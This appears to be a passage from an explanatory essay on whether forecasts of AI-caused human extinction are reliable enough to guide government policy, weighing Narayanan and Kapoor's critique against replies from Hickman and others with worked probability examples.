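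| Policy | Redesign costs $1,500 | Redesign costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never redesign | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Always redesign | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Redesign only after a warning | $89,500 | $205,000 |

With the cheaper redesign, it pays to act on the forecaster's warnings even though more than four in five are false. With the more expensive one, acting on them doubles the firm's costs. Her reliability is the same in both columns, so there is no general level she must reach before a decision-maker should listen to her. The accuracy she needs depends on what the precaution costs, what it prevents and what the decision-maker would have done without her.

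Outright belief requires at least a 50% chance of being right, but precautions often make sense at far lower probabilities. If the possible loss is large enough, even a 1% risk can justify an expensive precaution, so very uncertain estimates have a lot of influence over decisions about the worst outcomes.

### Should probabilities of extinction inform policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), think governments should not let such estimates have this influence. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, or to companies using the results, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject. For example, banning the open release of AI models would make people give up real benefits because of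 a speculative risk. The estimate behind such a policy must meet an absolute standard of justification, so being better than another forecaster's estimate isn't enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of extinction caused by AI can't be estimated the way insurers estimate the risk of a car accident, from the records of similar drivers, because no past event is similar enough. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal writes that extending a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this estimate would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

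Scientists can also estimate a risk from a theory. Nobody in modern times has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing comparable exists for AI, so forecasters' numbers are just guesses. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

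Narayanan and Kapoor say that a good record on other questions can't show whose guess about extinction to trust, because extinction is too different from anything forecasters have predicted before. If someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her. They add that it is hard to tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates very small risks. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show from Brier scores that she is worse than someone who always gives the true probability.

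That calculation shows that an overall Brier score is a bad test for exaggeration of small risks. A better test is to look only at the events to which a forecaster gave 1%. If their true probability was one in a million, almost certainly none of 300 independent events would happen, whereas if it was 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of none happening. This test can detect exaggeration of small risks in general, but no one can check whether a forecaster who is good at other small risks is also good at this one.

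Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules infinitely penalize anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to give higher estimates. Averaging the estimates wouldn't remove biases like these.

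They say that if we trust any of the estimates, we should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The tournament's later results weaken that advice, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts were less wrong about AI.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that nobody can avoid estimating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Hickman asks by how much, since comparing the risk with and without restrictions requires an estimate, and stating that estimate as a number would make it easier to examine.

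One of Hickman's own examples illustrates this advantage. A skeptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a huge cyberattack that uses AI. If the attack happened, the skeptic would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the skeptic started with. If the skeptic had only said "very unlikely" each time, nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

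Hickman also argues that forecasts are useful because they change as evidence arrives. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and the invasion began on February 24. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, where troop movements and diplomacy give forecasters plenty of evidence. It is less clear which events should change an estimate of extinction from AI, and by how much.

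Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to basing policy on P(doom) estimates. The podcast notes for Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) nevertheless accuse them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how people should assign and revise probabilities.

A better reply starts with the government's decision. Suppose a restriction would do 5 units of harm but prevent 100 if a catastrophe were coming. A government that judges policies by their expected results and rejects the restriction is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 5%, even if it calls the estimates unreliable. As a reader commented on the essay, the risk could be higher or lower than estimated, so policies should also do well if it turns out to be high.

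Unreliable estimates are also sometimes good enough to act on. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1%, it doesn't matter much whether the true figure is 0.4% or 12%. Most of the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters gave estimates above 0.1%. Their disagreement does matter for a precaution worth taking only when the risk is above 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that if everyone's estimate is inflated, the true risk may be below 0.1% as well. That is possible, but they would have to argue that the estimates are biased, not just that they vary.

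Narayanan and Kapoor can also reject the assumption that governments should always act on expected results. Jurors who think a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty must still acquit, because the state needs a stronger justification to punish someone. An absolute standard for restricting AI development could work the same way. But courts accept some wrongful acquittals because the harm from each is limited, and failing to prevent extinction would be far worse. Narayanan and Kapoor allow less rigorous justification for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can help with those. If the standard can fall when a policy restricts people less, perhaps it should also fall when inaction could lead to much greater harm.

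Another comment on the essay points out a problem for both sides, which is that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a probability of extinction doesn't show that. Alexander explains why even a forecast that assumes the policy passes may not help. If voters elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, the economy may still be bad after their victory even though they didn't cause it. Similarly, governments might restrict AI because it has already become dangerous, so forecasters could expect more disasters with restrictions than without them, even if the restrictions work.

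Lohn accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available but would not reduce it to a single probability. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. A single estimate of one in three would leave out that range. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the higher one Plausibility, and the gap between them represents ignorance.

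The same method can discount an unreliable expert's forecast. Suppose an expert is 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen and 80% certain that it won't, but an analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies both figures by 0.3, which gives 6% for a catastrophe and 24% against one, and counts the remaining 70% as ignorance. The Belief in a catastrophe is then 6% and its Plausibility is 76%.

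This describes the evidence more accurately than a single figure of 20% does. But a precaution worth taking only if the probability is above 15% looks like a mistake at 6% and an obvious choice at 76%. That gap is a good reason to look for more evidence if the decision can wait. If it can't, the government needs a rule for choosing between those figures, which the expert's forecast doesn't provide.
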